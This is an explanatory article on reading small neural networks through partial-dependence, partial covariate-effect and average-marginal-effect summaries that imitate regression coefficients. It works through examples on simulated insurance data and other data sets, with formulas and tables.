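# Reading a neural network through covariate-effect plots that work like regression coefficients

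## What does a regression coefficient tell you, and why does a neural network not supply one?

A regression coefficient is how much a model's expected response changes when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. A feedforward neural network can predict the same response from the same inputs, often with smaller errors, but no single number inside it has that meaning. Covariate-effect plots are a substitute. An analyst changes one covariate (an input variable, such as age) and plots the change in the network's average prediction as a curve. In *Feedforward neural networks as statistical models*, McInerney and Burke (2023) proposed a version for small networks that directly imitates the regression coefficient. A related summary, the average marginal effect, gives one number instead of a curve.

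### Reading a linear model

McInerney and Burke's running example is a teaching data set on medical insurance in the United States. It has 1,338 rows, one for each primary beneficiary of an insurance plan, with the person's age, sex, body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), number of dependants on the plan, smoking status and region. The response is the year's total medical charges in thousands of dollars. The data are simulated, as Lantz (2013) states in *Machine Learning with R*, the textbook they come from. According to RDocumentation's *insurance* page, the simulation drew on demographic statistics from the US Census Bureau. Users sometimes treat the data as real. For example, a course exercise called *Interactions* presents the rows as the bills of 1,338 Americans in 2003.

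An ordinary linear regression on these data has one coefficient per covariate, except region, which has three. Region is coded as three columns of zeros and ones, and each column's coefficient compares one region with the north-east.

| Covariate | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −11.939 (0.988) | < 0.001 |
| Age, per year | 0.257 (0.012) | < 0.001 |
| Male | −0.131 (0.333) | 0.693 |
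| BMI, per point | 0.339 (0.029) | < 0.001 |
| Children, each | 0.476 (0.138) | < 0.001 |
| Smoker | 23.849 (0.413) | < 0.001 |
| North-west | −0.353 (0.476) | 0.459 |
| South-east | −1.035 (0.479) | 0.031 |
| South-west | −0.960 (0.478) | 0.045 |

Each additional year of age is associated with $257 more in charges, each additional point of BMI with $339 more, and each additional child with $476 more. A smoker's expected charges are $23,849 higher than those of a non-smoker of the same age, sex, BMI, family size and region.

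A 40-year-old non-smoking woman in the north-east with a BMI of 30 and no children has expected charges of −11.939 + 40 × 0.257 + 30 × 0.339 = 8.511, or $8,511. At 41, her expected charges would be $8,768, which is $257 more. Expected charges for a 60-year-old male smoker with three children would also rise by exactly $257 in a year, because the model adds its terms and every term except age cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. One number per covariate is therefore enough, but additivity is a strong assumption. The same model predicts charges of −$533 for an 18-year-old non-smoking woman in the north-east with a BMI of 20 and no children, although charges cannot be negative.

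McInerney and Burke separate two questions that such a table answers: whether there is any relationship at all, and what it looks like. The p-value bears on the first. It is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. The coefficient answers the second by giving the relationship's direction and size. A larger coefficient can have weaker evidence behind it. The coefficient for children is nearly twice the one for age, yet it lies only about 3.4 standard errors from zero, against 21 for age. The estimate for sex is less than half a standard error from zero, so the data are compatible with no difference between men and women. Size also depends on the unit, since a decade of age is associated with a difference of $2,570, which is more than the difference associated with five children.

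### Generalised linear models and their links

Many responses are not quantities that can take any value. A generalised linear model (GLM), which John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced in 1972, keeps the weighted sum of linear regression and passes it through one further function:

E[Y] = g⁻¹(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ)

Here E[Y] is the expected response, x₁ to xₚ are the covariates, β₁ to βₚ are their coefficients, β₀ is the intercept, and g is a function that the analyst chooses to suit the response. In linear regression, g leaves its input unchanged.

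The function g is the link. If the response is yes or no, its expected value is a probability, and logistic regression uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the link. The inverse of that link is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For counts, Poisson regression usually uses the logarithm as its link, so that predictions stay positive. A GLM coefficient is a constant change on the link scale, where the model is a sum, but the size of the resulting change on the response scale depends on the starting point. Machine-learning texts sometimes use "link" for the inverse function instead. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), which treats the GLM as a forerunner of the neural network, uses "sigmoid link" to mean g⁻¹ in logistic regression.

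### From the GLM to a network with one hidden layer

A shallow network, one with a single hidden layer, computes

NN(x) = φₒ[γ₀ + Σₖ γₖ φₕ(Σⱼ ωⱼₖ xⱼ)]

In the formula, xⱼ is one person's value of covariate j, with j running from 0 to p. The value x₀ is always 1, so ω₀ₖ acts as an intercept. The weight ωⱼₖ connects covariate j to node k, one of q hidden nodes, and the inner sum is that node's net input. The activation function φₕ, often the logistic function, transforms the net input into the node's output. The weight γₖ connects node k to the network's output, and γ₀ is the output's intercept. The output activation φₒ is typically the identity for a continuous response and the logistic function for a yes-or-no response.

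A network with p covariate columns and a single hidden layer of q nodes has (p + 2)q + 1 weights. The insurance data have eight covariate columns, so a network with two hidden nodes has 21 weights, while the linear model has nine coefficients. McInerney and Burke note that for a continuous response with normal errors, maximum likelihood without a penalty on the weights chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared residuals, as it does in linear regression.

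Without the hidden layer, the formula reduces to φₒ[ω₀ + Σⱼ ωⱼxⱼ], which is a GLM with φₒ in place of g⁻¹. In *neuralnet*, the paper behind an R package for training networks, Günther and Fritsch (2010) conclude that the weights of such a network are the regression parameters of the GLM. A network with a hidden layer still contains a GLM, but one that takes the outputs of the hidden nodes as its inputs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes a deeper network as a GLM fitted to a learned representation of the inputs. The network therefore does contain regression coefficients, γ₁ to γ_q, but they belong to the outputs of the hidden nodes, which have no names or units and which nobody measured.

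### Why the input weights are not coefficients

Each covariate now has q weights instead of one. McInerney and Burke fitted a two-node network to insurance data after rescaling the numeric variables to mean zero and unit variance. In that network, BMI has a weight of 0.02 into one node and 3.49 into the other, and the weights for children are 0.12 and −0.22. Neither weight in a pair is the covariate's effect, and nor is their average, because each weight feeds a different node with its own position on the activation curve and its own γₖ.

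Calculus shows what the effect is. Write sₖ for the net input of node k. The slope of the expression inside φₒ with respect to covariate j is

Σₖ γₖ ωⱼₖ φₕ′(sₖ)

In a GLM the corresponding slope is βⱼ. The network's slope has an extra factor, φₕ′(sₖ), which is the steepness of the activation curve at the node's net input. That input depends on every covariate with a weight into the node. For the logistic function, the steepness is 0.25 at a net input of zero and falls towards zero on either side. A change in BMI can therefore move a node to a flatter part of its curve and weaken the effect of age, even though no weight has changed.

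Günther and Fritsch print a network with two hidden nodes, small enough to check by hand. They trained it on data from 248 women in a case-control study of infertility, with age, number of births, and numbers of earlier induced and spontaneous abortions as covariates. Their package reports the slope above for each woman, on the log-odds scale, as a "generalised weight". For a woman of 42 with one birth and one induced abortion, the slope in age is 0.149. For a woman of 39 with six births and at least two induced abortions, it is 0.0004, more than 300 times smaller. The two women are nearly the same age and the network's weights are the same for both, so the difference comes almost entirely from the other covariates.

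The weights in this network are misleading in size and in sign. Age has a weight of 2.93 into one node and −0.12 into the other, but its entire effect comes through the smaller weight. Multiplying 2.93 by any adult's age gives a net input above 50, where the logistic function equals 1 to more than twenty decimal places. The first node therefore outputs 1 for every woman in the data and serves only as a second intercept. Age's effect through the second node is positive because that node's output weight is also negative, at −5.14.

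### Many sets of weights, one function

Even the sign of −0.12 is an accident of the fit. The logistic function has the property that φₕ(−t) = 1 − φₕ(t), and so

γₖ φₕ(sₖ) = γₖ − γₖ φₕ(−sₖ)

An analyst can reverse the sign of every weight into node k, reverse the sign of γₖ, and add the old γₖ to γ₀ without changing any prediction. In the infertility network, this turns −0.12 into 0.12 and −5.14 into 5.14. Renumbering the hidden nodes doesn't change any prediction either. With two choices of sign for each of q hidden nodes and q! ways to order them, 2^q · q! different sets of weights give the same function. That is eight sets for two hidden nodes and 46,080 for six.

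Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that no other changes to the weights leave the network's predictions unchanged, provided that no node is redundant. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary proof for networks whose activation is the hyperbolic tangent, which is the logistic function stretched and shifted. A node is redundant if all its covariate weights are zero, if its output weight is zero, or if it duplicates another node up to sign. Redundancy allows even more sets of weights to give the same predictions. For example, when the output weight γₖ is zero, the weights into node k can take any values. The infertility network comes close to this in practice, since doubling the weight of 2.93 would not visibly change any woman's prediction.

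Another popular activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. It allows infinitely many equivalent settings of the weights and biases, even without a redundant node. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, each hidden node has a positive scaling factor that can be chosen freely. For example, doubling a node's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

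All these settings give the same predictions, so a summary computed from predictions alone has the same value whichever equivalent set of weights the software returns, while a summary of the raw weights generally does not. But training starts from random weights and can stop at different functions. Günther and Fritsch trained the same two-node architecture on the infertility data in three ways; one run ended with an error of 125.2 and the other two at about 158.1. Effects computed from the predictions of those runs need not agree.

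### What the network offers in return

The reason to use a neural network despite these difficulties is accuracy. McInerney and Burke compared the models by five-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the rows into five parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the other four. The linear model's root mean squared error was 6.107 (±0.146), or about $6,107 per person. A network with only two hidden nodes had an error of 4.634 (±0.144), which is about a quarter lower. The difference is about ten times either ± figure.

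A GLM falls behind when the true relationship is curved or when covariates interact, meaning that one covariate's effect depends on the value of another. *Machine Learning with High-Cardinality Categorical Features in Actuarial Applications* (2023) lists as a limitation of GLMs that the analyst has to build curves and interactions into the covariates by hand. Students do this with the insurance data in the exercise in *Interactions*, where they look at a graph, create an indicator for a BMI of 30 or more, and let it interact with smoking and other covariates. A network doesn't need these terms added by hand, because the slope formula already lets every effect vary with every covariate. But the comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the figure of 6.107 comes from a linear model with none of these terms, and part of the gap is due to leaving them out.

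Anything that imitates a coefficient also needs inputs for which "one unit more" means something, such as years, BMI points, number of children, or a switch from non-smoker to smoker. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts such tabular data, where each variable is meaningful, with images, sound and text, where a single pixel, bit or word is not useful on its own. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) likewise observes that people can often understand the columns of a table directly, unlike raw pixel values or the strings of numbers that encode words. The same pixel can be part of a face in one photograph and a wall in the next, so the average effect of brightening it has no useful meaning. Tokens, the fragments of text that language models read, are even less suitable, because adding one to a token's number in the vocabulary replaces it with an unrelated fragment.

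*Interpretable Machine Learning* also reports that most machine-learning methods reach similar accuracy on tabular data, while neural networks have a clear advantage on raw data. Coefficient-like summaries therefore suit the kind of data on which a network is least certain to be worth fitting, and a comparison such as 4.634 against 6.107 has to be repeated for each data set.

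## How is a partial-dependence curve turned into a plot that reads like a coefficient?

An analyst can find a covariate's effect from a network's predictions, though not from its weights, and can compute as many predictions as necessary. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes how to average these predictions into one curve per covariate, the partial-dependence (PD) curve. Friedman wanted to interpret gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, but noted that the curve works for any prediction method, including neural networks. Computing the curve takes four steps.

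1. Choose a value of the covariate, such as an age of 40.
2. Set the covariate to that value in every row of the data, and leave the other columns as they are.
3. Compute the model's prediction for each altered row, and take the average.
4. Repeat with other values, and plot the averages against them.

In symbols, for a network and n rows of data,

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ NN(x, zᵢ)

where x is the chosen value and zᵢ stands for the observed values of all the other covariates in row i.

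In the insurance data, PD(40) for age is the average predicted charge if all 1,338 beneficiaries were 40 years old but kept their own sex, BMI, number of children, smoking status and region. PD(41) is the average for the same people at 41. Comparing the two holds the other inputs fixed, as a regression coefficient does. Changing only age may produce some unlikely people, which becomes a serious problem when covariates are correlated.

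Friedman showed that the PD curve captures the whole shape of a covariate's effect if the model either adds that effect to the contribution of the other covariates or multiplies the two. In other models, the shape differs from row to row, so the PD curve averages curves with different shapes. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting these curves separately as individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

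Plots of a network's input effects slightly predate Friedman's paper. In *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, Plate, Bert and colleagues (2000) plotted each input's effect, and that effect's departures from a straight line, for a network that modelled how smoking and drinking affect lung cancer risk. Their method needed only the network's inputs and outputs, so it would have worked for other models too. Goldstein and colleagues considered it the closest forerunner of their own plots, but noted that no software for it was readily available.

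### Subtracting one average from another

A PD curve shows levels, such as an average predicted charge of so many dollars at age 40, whereas a regression coefficient is a change. McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain a change by subtracting one point on the PD curve from another:

β̂(x, d) = PD(x + d) − PD(x)

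The analyst chooses the step d, and β̂ is the usual symbol for an estimated regression coefficient. A partial covariate-effect (PCE) plot graphs β̂(x, d) against the starting value x. Both averages run over the same rows, so the PCE is also the average change in the rows' predictions when the covariate goes from x to x + d. To compute it this way, the code in McInerney's R package statnn, *R/pce.R* (2024), sets the column to x, predicts, adds d, predicts again and averages the differences, by default at 101 values of x. For the insurance data, that makes about 270,000 predictions per covariate, which takes little computation for a network with two hidden nodes.

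A function with two covariates is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x, z) = 4σ(x) + 6σ(x + 2z − 2)

Here σ is the logistic function, and z is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. The function is a shallow network with two hidden nodes. The covariate x has a weight of 1 into each node, z has a weight of 2 into the second node only, and the output weights are 4 and 6.

To find the PD curve of x, average the predictions for the two kinds of row. With z = 0 the prediction is 4σ(x) + 6σ(x − 2), and with z = 1 it is 10σ(x). Half of each gives

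PD(x) = 7σ(x) + 3σ(x − 2)

At x = 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(−2) is about 0.119, so PD(0) = 3.5 + 0.358 = 3.858. The same calculation gives the other values.

| x | Prediction if z = 0 | Prediction if z = 1 | PD(x) | PCE with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 5.00 | 3.86 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 4.54 | 7.31 | 5.92 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 6.52 | 8.81 | 7.67 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 8.20 | 9.53 | 8.86 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 9.21 | 9.82 | 9.52 | 0.29 |

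Each PCE value is the next PD value minus the current one, calculated before rounding. Raising x from 0 to 1 in every row raises the average prediction by 2.07, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 1.74. In a linear model, both numbers would equal the coefficient of x.

Replacing the weights with an equivalent set, for example by reversing the signs in the second node, would not change these numbers because the predictions would stay the same.

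### Why a linear effect gives a horizontal line

Suppose first that the model is linear in x, so that each prediction is βx plus something that depends only on the other covariates. Then PD(x) = βx + c, where c is the average of the other terms, and

β̂(x, d) = β(x + d) + c − βx − c = βd

The starting value x cancels out, so the PCE plot is a horizontal line at height βd. When the step d is one unit, that height is the regression coefficient β.

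If the PD curve is x² instead, then

β̂(x, d) = (x + d)² − x² = 2xd + d²

This is also a straight line, but it slopes. With d = 1, the effect of adding one unit is 1 when the starting value is 0, 3 when it is 1, and 5 when it is 2. Each extra unit has a larger effect than the one before, so the underlying relationship is not linear.

When a curve levels off, its PCE shrinks towards zero. For example, PD(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ climbs quickly from zero and then flattens out just below 1. Its PCE is e⁻ˣ(1 − e⁻ᵈ), which for d = 1 is 0.63 at x = 0, 0.23 at x = 1 and 0.09 at x = 2. The network in the table levels off in a similar way, and its PCE has shrunk to 0.29 by x = 4.

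McInerney and Burke write that a covariate's effect is linear if its PCE does not differ significantly from a straight line. This is a slip, because x² would then count as a linear effect, since its PCE is a sloped straight line. The effect is linear only if the line is horizontal. They follow this stricter rule with the insurance data, where they call the relationship between charges and number of children linear because its PCE appears constant.

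A PD curve that isn't straight can also produce a horizontal PCE, though this is mostly a theoretical concern. If the curve is a straight line plus a wave that repeats exactly every d units, the wave cancels in the subtraction. Trying a second step size would reveal the wave. A horizontal PCE also indicates a constant effect only over the range where it appears. Logistic hidden nodes flatten out at both ends, so in a network with an ordinary numerical output, every PCE approaches zero when x moves far enough in either direction.

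### Sign, height and shape

The average prediction rises over the next d units where the PCE is positive and falls where it is negative. Where the PCE crosses zero, the average prediction is the same at both ends of the step, so a smooth PD curve either turns around somewhere in between or is flat. For x² with d = 1, the PCE crosses zero at x = −0.5, because the curve has the same height at −0.5 and 0.5, and the curve's lowest point is halfway between them.

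The height is in the units of the response. In the insurance example, it is the change, in thousands of dollars, for a step of d. For a yes-or-no response whose predictions are probabilities, a height of 0.03 is a rise of three percentage points.

The average prediction falls only where the PCE is negative. Where the PCE is positive but falling, the average prediction still rises, but more slowly. In the table, the PCE drops from 2.07 to 0.29 while the average prediction climbs from 3.86 to 9.52. A rising PCE means that the PD curve is bending upwards, which can happen while the curve is still going down.

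The plot also places features of the curve too far to the left, by about half a step. The value at x describes the change in the curve between x and x + d, so it reflects the slope around the middle of that interval. For x² this is exact, since 2xd + d² equals d times the slope at x + d/2. In the two-node example, the PD curve is steepest near x = 0.3, but the PCE with d = 1 is highest near −0.2. For age, the shift is trivial with a step of one year, but if a PCE with a step of 14 years peaks at 45, the underlying curve is steepest at about 52.

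### Choosing the step

McInerney and Burke suggest a step of either one unit or one standard deviation, but allow any other value. With a one-unit step, the plot reads like an ordinary regression coefficient. A step of one standard deviation, which measures how widely a covariate's values spread around their mean, makes effects easier to compare between covariates with different units. It also multiplies a linear model's coefficient by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of age were 14 years, the linear model's $257 per year would appear as a line at 14 × 0.257 = 3.598, or $3,598, and a reader who took that for the effect of one year would overstate the effect by a factor of 14.

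Other authors treat the choice of step as part of the research question. In *fmeffects*, an article about an R package for measuring such changes, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) recommend a step that makes sense in context, such as one kilogram of body weight rather than one gram. If no step stands out, they suggest one unit or a measure of spread, for example a standard deviation or a percentage of the range that holds the middle half of the values. They also list the choice as a limitation, because a different step can give a different interpretation.

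The PCE is a forward difference, in the terminology of *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022). It compares x with x + d, whereas a backward difference would compare x with x − d, and a central difference would compare x + d with x − d. The PCE does not divide by the step, so its height grows with d. The PCEs of consecutive steps add up, so in the two-node example, the PCE from 0 with d = 2 is 2.07 + 1.74 = 3.81.

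A long step can hide changes in the curve. For x², a step of d = 2 from x = −1 gives a PCE of zero, although the curve falls by 1 and then rises by 1. For a count such as the number of children, the standard deviation is usually not a whole number, so a step of that size involves predictions for families with a fraction of a child. A step of one child avoids this.

The calculation uses predictions at x + d, so the upper end of the plot can also rely on predictions beyond the data. The defaults in *R/pce.R* suit covariates rescaled to mean zero and unit variance. They run x from −3 to 3 with a step of one standard deviation, so the last point uses predictions at four standard deviations above the mean, where many data sets have no rows. Ending the plot one step below the largest observed value avoids this problem.

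If the analyst standardized the covariate and response before training the network, the effects must be converted back to original units before the plot can be read in, for example, dollars and years. Suppose the covariate has standard deviation sₓ and the response has standard deviation s_y. A step of d original units is d/sₓ standardized units, and multiplying the resulting PCE by s_y converts it to the response's original units. The response's mean doesn't need to be added back because it cancels in the subtraction. McInerney and Burke plot their curves on the original scales in this way.

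### Binary and categorical covariates

A binary covariate such as smoking status can only step from 0 to 1. The analyst sets it to 0 in every row and averages the predictions, then sets it to 1 in every row and averages again. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a single point instead of a curve, and in a linear model this difference equals the coefficient. Both averages include all the smokers and non-smokers, so a difference in age between the two groups does not affect the comparison.

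Region is harder to handle because it occupies three columns, and *R/pce.R* changes one column at a time. When it sets the south-west column to 1 in every row, a person from the north-west is coded as living in both regions. This is harmless in a linear model because the other terms cancel, but a network can give any output for an impossible combination. The usual definition for categorical covariates, which Scholbeck and colleagues set out, avoids this by placing every row in the reference category and then in each of the other categories in turn. With the north-east as reference, the four regions give three effects, each comparing two valid codings.

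Löwe and colleagues use a variant for their own measure. To find the effect of rain on bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., they switch the dry days to rain and average the change over those days only, whereas a PCE compares rain with no rain on every day in the data.

### Comparing rows above and below the median

A simpler summary leaves the rows unaltered. McInerney and Burke (2024), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, split the data at a covariate's median, average the network's predictions in each half, and subtract the lower half's average from the upper half's. They exclude rows exactly at the median. For a binary covariate, the two groups are the zeros and the ones. They offered the result, τ̂, as a rough overview to accompany a method for choosing the size of a network.

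The size of the step can't be read from τ̂ alone. For a normally distributed covariate, the means of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, so τ̂ corresponds to a larger change than either step suggested for a PCE plot. A more serious problem is that the two halves contain different people, who may also differ in other ways.

In the two-node example, suppose x is 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half, and z is still 1 in half of the rows. The PCE from 0 to 1 is then 2.07 however x and z are related, but τ̂ varies. If x and z are unrelated, τ̂ is also 2.07. If z always equals x, the upper half contains only rows with x = 1 and z = 1, and the lower half only rows with x = 0 and z = 0, so τ̂ is 7.31 − 2.72 = 4.60 (calculated from unrounded values). If z is always the opposite of x, τ̂ is 4.54 − 5.00 = −0.46, which is negative even though increasing x raises the prediction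 in every row.

Friedman explained that averaging predictions over only the rows with a given value of x includes apparent effects that come only from the association between x and the other covariates. Partial dependence leaves that association out because it averages over all rows at every value of x.

McInerney and Burke applied τ̂ to the prices of 625 Airbnb listings in the Dún Laoghaire–Rathdown area of Dublin. With numerical variables rescaled, the number of guests had an effect of 1.38 on the logarithm of the price. Larger listings are probably more often entire homes than private rooms, so part of that effect is probably due to the type of room. The number of reviews per month had an effect of only 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.21. Yet removing this variable from the network worsened the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of weights,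 by 89.56, compared with 64.02 for removing the type of room.

McInerney and Burke inferred that the number of reviews has a non-linear effect that disappears in the overall average. That is plausible, because a curve that rises and then falls can have the same mean in both halves, and its PCE plot would cross zero. But a steady effect can also disappear from τ̂ if the other covariates offset it. In the example where z is the opposite of x, the other covariate more than offsets the effect.

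Output from interpretnn, their R package for fitted networks, contains a similar discrepancy. In the package's example, which predicts house values in the Boston area, the summary table gives an estimate of −0.85 for the share of land used for non-retail business, more than 11 standard errors from zero. That covariate's weights into the two hidden nodes are −0.03 and 0.00, and the output weights are 3.61 and 1.50. The logistic function's slope is never more than 0.25, so a one-unit increase in the covariate can change a prediction by at most about 0.03. A Wald test, which checks whether a covariate's weights could all be zero, gives a p-value of 0.947. The estimate of −0.85 is therefore too large to be the effect of a one-unit increase. It seems to come from comparing actual places, where industrial areas also differ from the rest in pollution, taxes and house size.

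## How is the effect reduced to one number, and what does averaging hide?

A PCE plot can have a different height at every starting value, but a regression table gives one number per covariate. The usual single number for a non-linear model is the average marginal effect (AME). To compute it, an analyst raises the covariate in every row from its observed value and averages the changes in prediction. For age in the insurance data, the analyst adds one year to the actual age of each of the 1,338 beneficiaries, whereas a PCE starts by giving them all the same age.

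### Forward differences and derivatives

The AME has two common definitions. One is an average of forward differences with a step of d:

AME = (1/n) Σᵢ [NN(xᵢ + d, zᵢ) − NN(xᵢ, zᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the covariate's observed value in row i, and zᵢ stands for that row's other covariates. The other definition averages the slope of the prediction at each row:

AME = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂NN(xᵢ, zᵢ)/∂x

Statisticians also call the derivative version the average partial effect or the average derivative effect. In a linear model without interactions, the derivative version and the forward version with a one-unit step both equal the covariate's coefficient. In a network, the two versions usually differ from each other.

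The forward and derivative AMEs differ for the two-node function f(x, z) = 4σ(x) + 6σ(x + 2z − 2). Suppose the data have two rows, (x, z) = (0, 0) and (1, 1). Increasing x by one unit raises the prediction by 1.82 in the first row and 1.50 in the second, so the forward AME is 1.66. The slopes with respect to x are 1.63 and 1.97, so the derivative AME is 1.80.

Scholbeck and colleagues recommend forward differences, mainly for a geometric reason. A derivative is the slope of the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at one point. They point out that interpreting a derivative requires a step, even though computing it doesn't. Someone who reads it as the effect of one more unit is following the tangent to x + 1, while the prediction follows the curve. The secant, a straight line through the predictions at x and x + 1, rises by exactly the change in the prediction. At the row (1,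 1) the curve is flattening, so the tangent rises by 1.97 when the prediction rises by only 1.50, an overstatement of almost a third. Scholbeck and colleagues also drew an example in which the tangent's error is nearly as large as the change in the prediction.

They also object that derivatives fail for models built from decision trees. These models' predictions are flat between jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every row. The objection doesn't apply to a network with logistic hidden nodes, whose predictions change smoothly.

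The derivative AME still has the advantage of not requiring a step size. Two analysts with the same network and data will compute the same derivative AME, but their forward AMEs can differ if they choose different steps, even after dividing by the step. In the two-row example, the AME per unit of x is 1.80 for the derivative, 1.66 for a step of one and 1.51 for a step of two.

Derivatives also have an established statistical theory. *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (Klyne and Shah, 2023) traces it to work by Thomas Stoker in 1986. If the expected response is θx + g(z), where g can be any function of the other covariates, the derivative AME equals θ, so it extends the regression coefficient to models that have none. Under assumptions about confounding, it is also the average change in outcome, per unit of x, that would result from raising everyone's x by a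 tiny amount. Work on the theory continues in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025), which uses limits on how strongly an unmeasured variable can alter the covariate's distribution.

But the theory concerns the true relationship, and a fitted model's slopes can be far from the true ones. Klyne and Shah warn that a method trained to predict well can give arbitrarily bad derivatives. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model never moves a prediction by more than 0.01, yet it changes the slope by up to 10. It changes a forward difference by at most 0.02. Small networks with a penalty on large weights are unlikely to contain anything so extreme, but the example is a reason to prefer forward differences whenever the question is about a change of ordinary size, such as a year of age.

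### Effects for an average or a chosen person

Two older summaries compute the effect for one artificial row instead of averaging effects over the data. For the marginal effect at the means (MEM), the analyst sets every covariate to its sample mean and then raises the one of interest. For a marginal effect at representative values (MER), the analyst chooses the starting values, such as those of a 40-year-old non-smoking woman with a BMI of 30 and no children.

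An MER has a clear interpretation as the effect for a particular kind of person. The MEM is harder to defend because the average person may not exist. In the two-row example, the means are x = 0.5 and z = 0.5, and the MEM for a one-unit change in x is 2.25. But z can only be 0 or 1, and at x = 0.5 the effect would be 1.95 with either value, so the MEM is too large in both cases. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (Feltham, 2026) describes a partial remedy for categorical variables, which is to compute the effect separately in each category and weight the results by how common the categories are. This gives 1.95 in the example.

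Feltham reports that researchers increasingly prefer the AME because it represents the whole sample, and that they used to lean towards the MEM because software was slow. In the insurance data, the forward AME of one covariate takes 2,676 predictions and the MEM takes two, but the difference in computing time hardly matters for a small network.

### When the AME equals the average height of the PCE curve

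It is tempting to estimate the AME by taking the average height of a PCE plot, but this can give a different answer. Write Δ(x, z) for the change in prediction when x rises by d and the other covariates stay at z. In the two-node function, with d = 1, the changes are:

| Starting x | Δ if z = 0 | Δ if z = 1 | PCE, with half the rows at each z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
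| 2 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The AME averages Δ over the n combinations of x and z that the rows contain. The PCE at a given x averages Δ over every row's z, so averaging the PCE over all the observed values of x gives

(1/n²) Σⱼ Σᵢ Δ(xⱼ, zᵢ)

The average PCE pairs every observed x with every observed z. If the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the AME averages only the effects at those rows, 1.82 and 1.50, and comes to 1.66. The average PCE also includes 2.31 and 1.99, the effects at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are not in the data, and comes to 1.90.

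The two averages agree if Δ doesn't depend on z, because it then doesn't matter which z goes with which x. They also agree if x is independent of the other covariates in the sample, so that every combination occurs as often as the separate frequencies imply. For example, if the data had one row for each of the four combinations, both averages would be 1.90.

Scholbeck and colleagues prove a related result for models that are linear in x, even if x interacts with another variable. In 2x + 3xz, for example, each extra unit of x adds 2 + 3z, which depends on z but not on the starting value of x. The PCE is therefore a horizontal line whose height is the AME.

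Klyne and Shah describe the average partial effect as the average slope of the partial-dependence (PD) plot, without mentioning any such condition. In the two-row example, the slope of the PD curve averages 2.02 over the two observed values of x, while the derivative AME is 1.80.

Estimating the average from a plot by eye adds another error. The reader gives each stretch of the horizontal axis equal weight, even the ends, where there are few rows, whereas the AME weights each row equally.

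### Curvature, interaction and cancellation

An AME averages the effect over the covariate's own values and over the other covariates. A PCE plot averages only over the other covariates, so it can show how the effect varies across the covariate's own values, which the AME hides.

Löwe and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 731 days of bicycle hires in Washington, D.C. They raised each day's temperature by 5 °C and excluded 48 days whose new temperature fell outside the observed range. The AME was 307 extra hires a day, but this combined an average increase of 728 on days at or below about 16 °C with an average decrease of 196 on warmer days. Because the sign of the effect depends on temperature itself, a PCE plot would probably have shown the reversal.

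A PCE plot is less useful when the effect depends on another covariate. In the table above, the PCE falls from 2.07 to 1.74 as the starting x goes from 0 to 1. The effect also falls for rows with z = 1, from 2.31 to 1.50, but it rises for rows with z = 0, from 1.82 to 1.99. Anyone who applied the plot to the z = 0 rows would get the direction of the change wrong.

Opposite effects can also cancel completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the response contains −5X₂ when a third covariate, X₃, is negative and +5X₂ otherwise, with both cases equally likely. They fitted a gradient boosting model, and its PD curve for X₂ was nearly flat. The PCE and the AME would also be close to zero, although X₂ strongly affects the prediction in every row. An AME near zero is therefore weak evidence that a covariate doesn't matter.

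### One curve per row

The most direct remedy is to skip the averaging. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot uses the same predictions as a PD curve but draws a separate curve for each row. Scholbeck and colleagues show that a row's forward difference is the vertical difference between two points on its ICE curve that are d apart horizontally. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the PD curve is flat, but the ICE plot shows one group of rising lines and one of falling lines.

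If the covariate doesn't interact with any other, the prediction is g(x) + h(z), and the ICE curves differ only in height. Parallel curves mean there is no interaction on the scale of the plot, though there may be one on another scale. Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues proposed two variants. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the lowest or highest observed value, so all the curves meet there. A derivative ICE plot shows each curve's slope, so the curves coincide if there is no interaction. The standard deviation of the slopes, plotted underneath, shows where they differ most.

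They applied these plots to a random forest that predicts median house values in the Boston area. The PD curve for the share of homes built before 1940 was almost flat, perhaps with a slight decline. In the centred plot the curves spread apart by up to about 14 per cent of the range of house values, and the slopes showed that this happened mainly where more than about 60 per cent of homes were old. Colouring the curves by average number of rooms suggested a reason. The predicted value rose with the share of old homes in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones.

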